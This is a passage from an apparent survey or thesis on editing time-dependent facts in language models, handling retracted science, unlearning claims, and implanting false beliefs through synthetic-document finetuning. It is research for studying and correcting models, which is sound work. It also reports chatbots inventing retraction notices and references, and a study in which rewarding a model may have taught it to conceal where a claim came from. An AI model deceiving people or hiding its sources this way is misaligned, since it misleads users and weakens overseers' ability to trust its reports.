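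The date takes a different route. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, carries it straight to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This transfer peaks around layers 10 to 15, and information about the subject follows at about layer 16. At first the shared subject makes the old-date and new-date states there more alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.82. They separate again only in the upper layers, where the similarity falls to about 0.70 as the date starts to affect the answer. *Does Time Have Its Place?*, a 2025 paper that Huang and colleagues cite in support, had already found attention heads (individual units of this mechanism) whose removal harms the recall of time-specific facts and little else.

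In an edited model, Huang and colleagues cut the connection from the date to the end of the prompt in one range of layers at a time. Cutting it in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts for which the model got both dated answers right from 74% to 23%. Cutting it in layers 9 to 15 made no difference, even though those layers include the connection's peak. So the model has to pass the date on in the early layers, even though the date affects the answer in later ones.

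These findings suggest why METO struggles. Write k_new and k_old for the keys at "States" when the prompt gives a date after or before the change of president. For any change ΔW to the weights,

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

The left side is the difference between what the edit adds for the two dates. If the keys are nearly equal, the right side is nearly zero, so the edit has to add nearly the same thing for both dates. It can't add a Trump value for 2025 and a Biden value for 2023. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no choice of optimiser can overcome.

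That is too strong, because the inequality doesn't make separate edits hopeless. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of their length, and a large enough ΔW could use that difference, though it would probably disturb some other facts. The limit is exact only when the date comes after the subject, because the keys are then identical. In Huang and colleagues' own results on GPT-J, AlphaEdit with a separate edit for each date got both answers right for 95.3% of real facts, hardly worse than PRISM Edit's 97.7%. Perhaps the later layers of GPT-J can extract the right answer from a blend of two values.

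PRISM Edit accepts that the site will hold one value and looks for a value that suits every date. The optimiser searches for a single δ that minimises

L_new + λ_old L_old + λ_bare L_bare + Ω(δ)

Each L is the same −log P as before, for a different question. For the presidency, L_new would use the answer "Trump" and a question with a date after the change, L_old "Biden" and a date before it, and L_bare "Trump" and no date. Ω discourages large changes and side effects. The λs set how much each question counts, and Huang and colleagues set both to 2. They then write the resulting value into the model's weights much as AlphaEdit does, and rely on the later layers to combine it with any date in the question.

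They tested this idea separately from the writing step by placing the value directly into the network at layer 8. For 100 facts, a value from the joint search gave the right answer to all three questions 98% of the time. A value from a search for the new answer alone gave the right answer to 100% of new-date questions, 97% of undated ones and 2% of old-date ones. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary edit loses Biden because the value reaching the later layers no longer contains him, though those layers can still apply the date.

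The undated term matters too, since few people who ask for the president's name add the year. PRISM Edit got at most 45% of undated questions right in trials without the term, and at least 69% in trials with it. Improving the past answers can also make the current ones worse. Raising λ_old from 1 to 2, with no undated term, improved the past answers from 67% to 77%, but at 3 the current answers fell to 64%.

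### TimeConflict and what the scores mean

Huang and colleagues also built a benchmark, TimeConflict, from Wikidata. It contains 22,708 records covering 24 relations. Each record gives an old answer, the answer that replaced it after the start of 2023, and the exact dates. One record has John Tory as head of Toronto's government until February 2023 and Olivia Chow from July 2023. A fictional version replaces each new answer with a random name (Thomas Müller for Toronto), so that no model can have learned it in training. They also added dates to CounterFact, an older benchmark whose new answers are deliberately untrue.

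The table gives the percentage results for Llama 3 8B on 1,000 real changes from TimeConflict. An answer counts as right only if the model writes the correct name.

| Editor | Current answer, dated question | Past answer, dated question | Current answer, undated question | Both dated answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 20.4 | 13.1 |
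| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 34.1 | 19.4 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 37.4 |

On the dated CounterFact, PRISM Edit got both dated answers right for 82.4% of records and AlphaEdit for 46.8%. On the fictional changes, PRISM Edit got both right for 22.8% and AlphaEdit for 6.5%.

Huang and colleagues gave MEMIT and AlphaEdit both the old fact and the new one, as two separate edits, which makes the comparison fairer to these older editors. AlphaEdit's 49.6% on past answers therefore shows how well it can reinsert an old fact, but is weak evidence of how much would survive an ordinary edit from Biden to Trump. The AToKe figures for ROME and MEMIT are better evidence of that.

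The first row of the table shows that Llama 3 gave the correct past answer in only 15.7% of cases before any editing, so the edits mostly had to add the past answer as well as the present one. The US presidency is unusually well known, and a model would be far more likely to have the old answer already. Huang and colleagues use Biden and Trump to illustrate the method but report no separate result for them, so it isn't clear whether this would make the edit easier or harder.

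PRISM Edit's 37.4% for both answers is close to the 36.0% expected if the two succeeded independently (59.2% of 60.8%). Its result on the dated CounterFact is also close to what independence would predict, while AlphaEdit does slightly worse than that on both datasets. So with PRISM Edit the old and new answers no longer seem to interfere with each other, and the remaining failures seem to come mostly from the ordinary difficulty of getting an edit to work. An analysis of 26 failures on the dated CounterFact supports this. In 25 of them, the value worked when Huang and colleagues placed it directly in the network, but not after they wrote it into the weights along with the other edits. In these failures, the model usually lost the new answer, not the old one.

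PRISM Edit's advantage over AlphaEdit depends on the model. For real changes, PRISM Edit got both answers right in 41.2% of cases on Qwen3-4B, compared with 19.2% for AlphaEdit. On the older GPT-2 XL, the figures were 47.7% and 6.7%, while on GPT-J the two methods nearly tied. GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights instead of changing them, beat both on Llama 3 with 93.5%, but only when the question matched the stored wording. On reworded and undated questions, it did no better than the unedited model.

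Fifty of the 1,000 records, forty about awards and ten about cast members, add a fact without replacing the earlier one. A novelist who wins a second prize, for example, has still won the first. An undated question about these records can have two right answers, and accepting only the newer one treats the older one as outdated, as if it were the name of a former office-holder.

The presidency would also test the method in ways that these experiments did not. The benchmark has exact dates, but the main experiments asked only about years, and 2025 had two presidents. If asked who was in office on 10 January 2025, the model should answer "Joe Biden". Each record has only one old answer and one new one, but Trump was also president from 2017 to 2021, so a full edit would need at least three periods, two of them his. Huang and colleagues leave both finer dates and longer histories to future work.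 The tests also cover only two of the four questions that define the target behaviour, who is president now and who was president at an earlier time. They don't check whether the model would say that "Joe Biden is president" used to be true, or that people were right to say so at the time.

### Removing the old answer

CoME takes the opposite approach by weakening the old answer while adding the new one. Jung and colleagues argue that after an ordinary edit, the two answers coexist in the model and interfere with each other.

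They start with the same δ as MEMIT, which pushes the model towards the new answer. They then run the same search for the old answer, which yields a second vector, δ′. Subtracting all of δ′ would do too much damage, since part of it helps the model respond to the prompt at all. They therefore estimate the part that the two vectors share, δ″, and keep it. The new target is

z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

with α at 0.1, and they apply the subtraction only to the 20% of components where it would be largest. This reduces the influence of the old answer without any guarantee that it has gone.

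After Huang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to give GPT-J both dated facts from CounterFact, the model answered 99.9% of questions about the current state correctly when the question included a date, but only 43.0% when it didn't. PRISM Edit, with its undated term, raised accuracy on the undated questions to 88.2% and still got 99.7% of the past answers right.

Jung and colleagues tested their method with 10,000 edits each on CounterFact and ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, using GPT-J and Llama 3. They checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the question, and whether facts they hadn't edited stayed the same. They didn't check whether the model could still answer questions about what used to be true. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so lowering the old answer's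 probability can improve the score by itself.

CoME improved the overall scores only slightly. On CounterFact, it raised MEMIT's score from 85.8 to 86.4 on GPT-J and left it at 78.2 on Llama 3. With PMET, a related editor, it added 0.2 points on GPT-J and 1.2 on Llama 3. In all four comparisons, adding CoME changed slightly more of the unedited facts than the original editor did alone.

CoME is probably the wrong tool for the presidency. It subtracts the old answer at a point where the model barely distinguishes one year from another, so weakening "Biden" for today would presumably weaken it for 2023 as well. If dated facts never stop being true, as Friedman and Halpern's argument implies, there is nothing about Biden to remove. Jung and colleagues concede in their limitations section that removal may be undesirable for facts that change with time, because older information can still be useful.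 Their worked example is instead a model that attributes a product called Motion to Microsoft when Apple makes it. Microsoft never made Motion, so the old answer was not right in any year.

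## A finding that was withdrawn: retracted scientific papers

In March 2023, Nature published a paper in which Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and ten co-authors claimed to have found a room-temperature superconductor. Superconductors carry electric current with no resistance, but the known ones work only in extreme cold or under enormous pressure. Dias's team reported that lutetium hydride with some nitrogen added superconducted at 21 °C and about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure, which is modest for this field. Nature retracted the paper that November, so a language model that learned the claim should now answer questions about it differently.

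### What the retraction withdrew

Eight of the eleven authors, not including Dias, asked for the retraction. They wrote that the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials" (AFP, 2023, *Room-temperature superconductor study retracted by Nature*). Chemistry World reports that they made the same complaint about the measurements. Nature's investigation found that doubts about the electrical resistance data were "credible, substantial and remain unresolved". Those data were central because a material must have zero resistance to be a superconductor.

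But neither the co-authors nor the journal concluded that the material fails to superconduct. As with the migraine trial, the retraction removed support for the claim without refuting it. It justifies only the first step of the Levi identity, giving up the belief that lutetium hydride superconducts at room temperature.

Dias has relied on this distinction himself. After Nature retracted an earlier superconductor paper of his in 2022, he told Chemistry World that the retraction did not question the superconductivity his team had observed. His logic was right, but it is no reason to believe the claim. Physical Review Letters was more exact when it withdrew another of his papers. After repeated attempts to find the raw data, the journal concluded that the article "is not supported by its data", according to Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024), though Dias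 stands by those data.

Evidence from other laboratories is needed to judge whether the lutetium claim is false. *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy* (2023) describes making nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride, cooling it to 10 K (−263 °C) and finding no superconductivity at pressures below 6 gigapascals. That range includes the 1 gigapascal at which Dias's team reported superconductivity. *No evidence of superconductivity in the compressed sample* (2023) also reports none between 0.9 and 6.5 gigapascals, but no nitrogen had entered that sample, so the experiment did not test the claimed material. However, *Evidence of Molecular Hydrogen in the N-doped LuH3 System* (2023) cites a preprint from the same year that reported evidence for the claimed superconductivity.

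The co-authors' complaint also makes the claim harder to refute, because if the paper misdescribed its materials, another laboratory can't be sure it has made the same materials. The claim has therefore lost its support and is probably false, but the evidence doesn't justify saying outright that it is false.

Scientists can also refute a claim without a journal retracting the paper. In July 2023, a South Korean group announced in a preprint that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Teams around the world tried to reproduce the result, and AFP reports that experts have largely agreed that LK-99 is not a superconductor. A language model can fairly say that the group's claim is false.

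What a model should say also depends on why the paper was retracted. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes of retraction as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. Only misconduct and mistakes suggest that the findings are unreliable. A plagiarised finding may be sound, in which case a model could cite the original paper instead. Some findings hold up even after a mistake is corrected. In 2018, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet and published a corrected analysis that reached a similar conclusion.

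The reason for a retraction can also refute the paper's claim. One paper presented a fossil cheetah, *Acinonyx kurteni*, as the earliest known species of cheetah, based on a single fossil. The fossil turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

### An answer in four parts

When someone asks whether lutetium hydride superconducts at room temperature, the model should state what the team claimed, where it published the claim, that the journal withdrew the paper and why, and how the claim stands now. For example:

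> A team led by Ranga Dias reported in Nature in March 2023 that nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride superconducts at room temperature under about 10,000 atmospheres of pressure. Nature retracted the paper that November because most of its authors said it misdescribed the materials and measurements, and because of serious doubts about the resistance data. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce the effect, and nobody has established that it is real.

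The publication details let a reader who has found the paper elsewhere recognise it. Giving the reason for the retraction and the finding's current standing keeps the reader from assuming that every retracted finding has been refuted. If the journal had withdrawn the paper only for plagiarism, the last sentence would be quite different.

Saying that a claim about lutetium hydride "was true until November 2023" would mean that the material lost a physical property when Nature published the retraction notice. Only the evidence available to readers changed that month.

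"I don't know" is harder to dismiss because it is literally correct about the physics, and it is all an agent could say after contraction. But it describes only the model's knowledge, and the useful information is about everyone's knowledge. A student with the 2023 paper open could reasonably conclude that the model hasn't come across it, and keep trusting the paper.

The answer "No, and it never was" was right for the migraine extract only because of the later trials. Without them, the right answer would have been that the evidence for it was gone. The thesis therefore needs another answer, "nobody has shown that", for claims that a journal has withdrawn but nobody has refuted.

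In April 2026, Springer Nature retracted a May 2025 article that reported that ChatGPT helps students learn. The publisher cited discrepancies in the article's meta-analysis (a calculation that pools earlier studies). By then the article had been widely cited, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). The retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students.

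### What models remember without searching

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models could identify retracted papers. He took 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023 and that had attracted unusual attention in the news, on social media and on Wikipedia. He gave the title and abstract of each to three open-weight models, run offline without web search, and asked whether the article had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said. All three models had training cutoffs at least nine months after the last of these retractions.

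GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%). All three missed the same 125 papers and recognised the same 14. If they had guessed independently at these rates, all three would have picked the same paper an average of about 0.5 times. So the models had learned something about a few well-known retractions.

Even a correct "yes" often came with a wrong explanation. Thelwall quotes Gemma 3's answer about the superconductor paper, which is not among the 161 because Nature retracted it in November. The model attributed the retraction to problems with reproducibility and "issues with data fabrication". The passages Thelwall quotes from the notice concern the origin of the materials, the measurements, the data processing and the reliability of the resistance data, but don't mention fabrication, which is a much more serious allegation.

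For comparison, Thelwall asked the same models about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. Given the full text, they wrongly said an article had been retracted 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, a rate of 0.11%. Nearly half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format, and the rate excludes them. Given only the title and abstract, the models made the same mistake 28 times in a similar number of answers. In one false alarm, a model made up an entire retraction notice, which named a journal that had never published the article and listed papers the article had supposedly copied.

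The low rate of false alarms is less impressive than it looks, because the models almost always answered "no", which by itself keeps false alarms low. Their answers also did not seem to reflect the quality of the research. When Thelwall asked whether the articles contained clear errors of method, the models answered "yes" for most of them, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97% of those in every journal.

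The wording of the prompt may have made the results understate what the models had learned about these retractions. The models were instructed to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replied that the text supplied contained no sign of a retraction. They may have searched only that text, without using what they had learned in training. But the papers were famous, so the models had a better chance than they would with an ordinary retraction.

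The models did much better when the text included a warning. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the three models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine answers.

### What ChatGPT does with a retracted claim

People ask what a paper's research shows or whether it is any good, but few ask whether it has been retracted. Thelwall and colleagues tested the first two kinds of question in September 2024 on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

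In one study, a language model rated 217 papers 30 times each from their titles and abstracts, using the four-star scale that the UK uses for university research. Most of the papers had been retracted, and the others had corrections or published warnings. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The model's training cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious criticism after it.

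The researchers had also mistakenly given the model two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. It scored them 1.01 and 1.13 stars on average. As with the word "RETRACTED" in a title, the model could use the information when the text included it.

Thelwall and colleagues then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers withdrawn only for duplication or ethical violations. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model called the claim true or probably true in 43.8% of answers, consistent with research in 9.5%, and partly true in 13.0%. It called the claim false in only 1.1%.

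A retracted claim may be true, so those figures are not an error rate. Thelwall and colleagues treat the truth of a retracted claim as unknown unless other research has settled it, and they found most of the claims too specialised to check. They were sure about the cheetah claim, though, and the model affirmed it more than a decade after the retraction.

The model was consistently doubtful about five claims, including three about COVID-19 and one about hearing aids and dementia. Perhaps its training text contained many corrections on these subjects, or OpenAI had trained it to be careful about them. On a less public subject, the training text may contain only one retraction notice and many pages that repeat the finding.

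### How long the old claim stays in circulation

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. Half of the citations in these two groups went uncorrected for more than 3.68 years, counted from the citation or the retraction, whichever came later.

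Journals are also slow to retract papers. For the problematic citations that Shi and colleagues analysed, the median time from publication to retraction was more than five years. A model trained on Wikipedia during those years would learn the claim without the warning, as would a human reader. By October 2024, pages with uncorrected citations had received more than 250 million views, although many of those readers would never have reached the sentence with the citation.

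Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected if an editor had removed it or added a visible warning to the main text. They did not count a label in the reference list, because casual readers may not look there. They note that removing a citation can be controversial when the retracted paper is part of the history of its subject. For example, an article on the search for room-temperature superconductors could hardly leave out Dias's work, but it can cite that work with a warning.

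Editors tended to correct citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them, and later when the retracted paper had many academic citations. The flags probably helped, since an editor has to know about a retraction to correct the citation, but this pattern doesn't prove that they caused the corrections.

### Models that can search

A model with web search could look up the retraction while answering, but tests of such systems have given mixed results. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and recognised a retraction 46 times. Grok 3 used one 69 times and recognised 32 retractions. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

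ChatGPT did far better than the 6,510 reports, none of which mentioned a retraction. The choice of papers may explain part of the difference. Yao and colleagues found them by searching PubMed, a medical database, for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that retrieved the same record would probably have retrieved the word too.

When the label is harder to see, a chatbot may judge a paper by its author's reputation instead. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 sound ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions. The rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's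 sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors'. Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, and some answers had changed to "worth double-checking", which doesn't tell the user whether a paper has been retracted.

Specialised research tools have done no better. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four of them with questions based on 21 retracted papers, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Elicit used five of the papers without mentioning the retractions, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. The cofounder of Consensus said its search engine had lacked good retraction data, and the company has since added some. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, got better results with a single well-publicised retraction, which several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA,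 flagged. He also points out that users can upload a retracted paper themselves. A copy saved before the retraction carries no warning, so the tool would have to check the paper's status elsewhere.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why it had been retracted. The table gives the number of papers for which each tool got all five answers right, and the number it included in an overview or list without a warning.

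| Tool | All five answers right | Retracted paper included without warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The standard is strict, since one poor answer fails the whole set and "heavily criticized" counts as wrong without the word "retracted". The sample is also small. The versions tested are more than a year old, so current systems may do considerably better. Still, none of the three tools sold for research got a complete set right. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of them rely on databases that aren't promptly updated with retraction notices.

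They recommend that research tools exclude retracted papers by default or label them clearly. For general chatbots, they prefer a label, because people may have historical or methodological reasons to ask about a retracted paper. Wikipedia's editors face the same choice. The preference for a label supports the four-part answer.

### Making the model forget the claim

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, try removing claims from the model instead. They group retracted, disproven and updated claims as outdated knowledge that a model should forget. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, includes 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote questions in several formats, such as multiple choice and true or false, and divided the questions into two sets. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set, then tested it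 on the other. If the model had forgotten the claim itself, its scores on both sets should have fallen.

With one common unlearning method, OLMo-3-7B's score on the questions used for training fell from 87.9% to 44.6%, but its score on the other questions fell only from 84.6% to 78.5%. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress answers to particular questions and leave the claim in place. Their results include an exception, in which another method's effect spread to the rest of the claim. Llama 3 8B's score on the other questions fell from 76.2% to 12.8%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 51.1%.

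A more basic problem with the target is that the benchmark counts a model as having forgotten when it stops giving the original answer, so a model that invents a different finding can score as well as one that explains the retraction. And a model that had really forgotten the lutetium claim couldn't warn the student with the paper open, because it would no longer contain the claim or the fact that Nature had withdrawn the paper.

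*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a more suitable measure for AI systems that do research. It penalises a system for using retracted work as support, but not for mentioning it neutrally as history, so it would not penalise the four-part answer. But the measure still depends on a journal having retracted the paper. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A large multi-laboratory study in 2016 found little support for the theory, but a failed replication doesn't oblige journals to retract the earlier papers, so a system that checked only for retractions could still present it as settled.

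## Replacing one belief with another: the oven temperature experiment

A model can stop repeating a claim without treating it as false. Suppose a maker trains a model not to recommend the migraine extract when a user asks about it by name. It might still include the extract in a weekly plan for someone with migraines, or back down when a user insists that it works. Most of Paul and colleagues' attempts to unlearn scientific claims had this result. A model that treated the claim as false would leave the extract out of the plan and continue to disagree with the user.

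The most thorough tests of this run in reverse. Researchers take a model that knows the truth and try to make it believe something false. They do this mainly for safety research, where it helps to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Its running example is the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

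### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to implant them

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The claims fall into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
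| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. |
| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days. |

The oven temperature claim is classed as egregious, partly because the full version also includes professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Each claim came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. The description answers some of the questions that a bare edit, like the one about the Space Needle, leaves unanswered. For instance, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law can cover whether a year is still the same length.

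The first method was prompting. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to give Llama before a conversation, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method that was also compared with PRISM Edit. For AlphaEdit, the researchers broke each description into single-sentence edits, such as changing "350F" to "450F" after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is".

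The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that present the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and did not train Llama to produce the marker. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug to a user who wanted advice on a career in health policy. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

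### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They can measure this without settling whether models really have beliefs. They test whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

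To test whether a model used the claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. A model that believed the 450°F claim should use that figure when writing code for a smart oven and account for it when describing safety rules for a commercial bakery. It should also budget differently for a bakery's equipment, since hotter ovens wear out at a different rate. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

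Prompting and document training did well here, though less so on practical tasks involving egregious claims. After document training, the false law of gravity affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly. It links a subject to an object, which suits "France" and "Paris" better than a story with many parts. The model didn't connect short edits into one account, and the extra words in long edits interfered with the link. Making more edits for each claim didn't help.

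Prompting and document training produced different results in the second test. In one version, the instructions included the sentence "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked the model to answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns arguing that the claim was wrong. Prompted models often gave up the claim, and models edited with AlphaEdit did too. Models trained on documents mostly kept their claims, except the least plausible ones, and sometimes defended them with details from the invented documents.

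A model might keep asserting a claim when challenged because it has learned to play a part. To test this, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it and the document-trained model in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. The pretending model gave up the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the document-trained model.

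More reasoning didn't help the models find the error either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The amount of reasoning had almost no effect, and the model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning included 350°F as common advice, but it still chose 450°F. A good correction would have a similar result, with the model still able to recall the old claim but no longer treating it as true.

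The third test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. A correction should produce this reversal. But the prompted models passed this test and still gave up the implanted claim when someone argued against it, so the probe's result alone is weak evidence that a correction has worked.

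A stricter version used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together and another 20 facts left alone. The researchers trained a new probe on 59 of these topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, but among those implanted through documents, it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it. Even its correct results may reflect something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a claim seemed.

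### Where document training fails

Document training was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. When Slocum and colleagues showed the models the true and false descriptions together and asked which was more likely, they expressed little belief in the egregious claims. The probability that the unaltered model assigned to the false answer predicted the training's success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

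The results for events after the cutoff need careful interpretation, because the unaltered model often already favoured the false version, in which the event never happened. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version was the likelier guess.

The implanted beliefs also weakened considerably when the researchers gave the models a simulated web search that returned the true description, and many models abandoned the false claim. But a search that returned the false description moved the unaltered model about as much in the other direction. The models seem to have relied on detailed search results more than on what they had learned, whichever was right. So a model trained to reject a retracted finding might well accept it again after retrieving a copy of the paper without a warning.

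### Labelling the documents as false

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also explained which parts were false. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones, even though the model easily spotted the notice when asked whether such a document was trustworthy.

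This result counts against handling retractions by labelling the papers and leaving them in the training text. Thelwall's models used the word "RETRACTED" when it appeared in the text they were given, but that doesn't mean they would have learned to doubt a labelled paper during training. The comparison isn't exact, since here 40,000 documents repeated each claim and the notices concerned the documents' purpose, not a journal's decision. Still, a retraction notice that is less detailed and appears less often seems unlikely to work better.

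One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with instructions at the start that said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. Their explanation is that the training taught the model to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instructions at the top of a document did not reliably keep the model from believing the claims.

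### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document training needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model to believe whatever appears in a field labelled "facts" in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, placing each claim in the field before the document about it. They then filled the field with claims the model had never seen and measured the belief rate, which is how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning the instructions as its source.

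On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in claims raised the rate by a roughly similar amount. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably raised these rates. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

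For most grades of claim, this model worked out consequences and made rough estimates nearly as well as one trained separately on each claim. It did worse in arguments where a user told it twice that reliable sources contradicted it. When it dealt with the false claims, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced "false", "wrong" and similar terms much less often than for the original model, and about as often as when the new model dealt with a true claim.

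Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the field. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. In at most 20% of cases, it did so without citing the instructions, so it was mostly following the field openly.

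That openness would matter little for a correction, because a model that says "according to the information I've been given, the journal retracted this trial" has answered the patient well enough. The weakness under pressure matters more, because patients do argue. This study did not test corrections, though, so using the field for them is only a possibility.

### What carries over to corrections

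These experiments suggest that a maker should write a correction into thousands of varied documents that use it. With Slocum and colleagues' method, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Variety also mattered. When they used 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of 40,000 varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. For the extract, the documents might include treatment guidelines that omit it, a pharmacist's advice column and a history of the retracted trial.

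Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made almost no difference. Stating the claim clearly and never contradicting it did help. So citing a famous journal may do little to strengthen a correction, and the correction may be much less effective if some of the documents still repeat the error.

Plausible claims were easier to implant, so a true correction, which fits with the rest of what the model has learned, could be easier to implant than the claim about cakes. The experiments don't show this, because the researchers implanted true claims only as a control for the stricter probe and didn't test whether those claims replaced an error.

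The bigger difference is that implanting a falsehood gives the model a new answer, such as another oven temperature, while removing a falsehood may leave it without one. The lutetium claim, for example, has no established replacement. A model could learn from documents that nobody has shown the claim to be true, but the scoring here would be a poor test of that. The researchers threw out ambiguous answers, so they would exclude most answers from a model that had become properly unsure.

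### RESTOR: does the truth come back?

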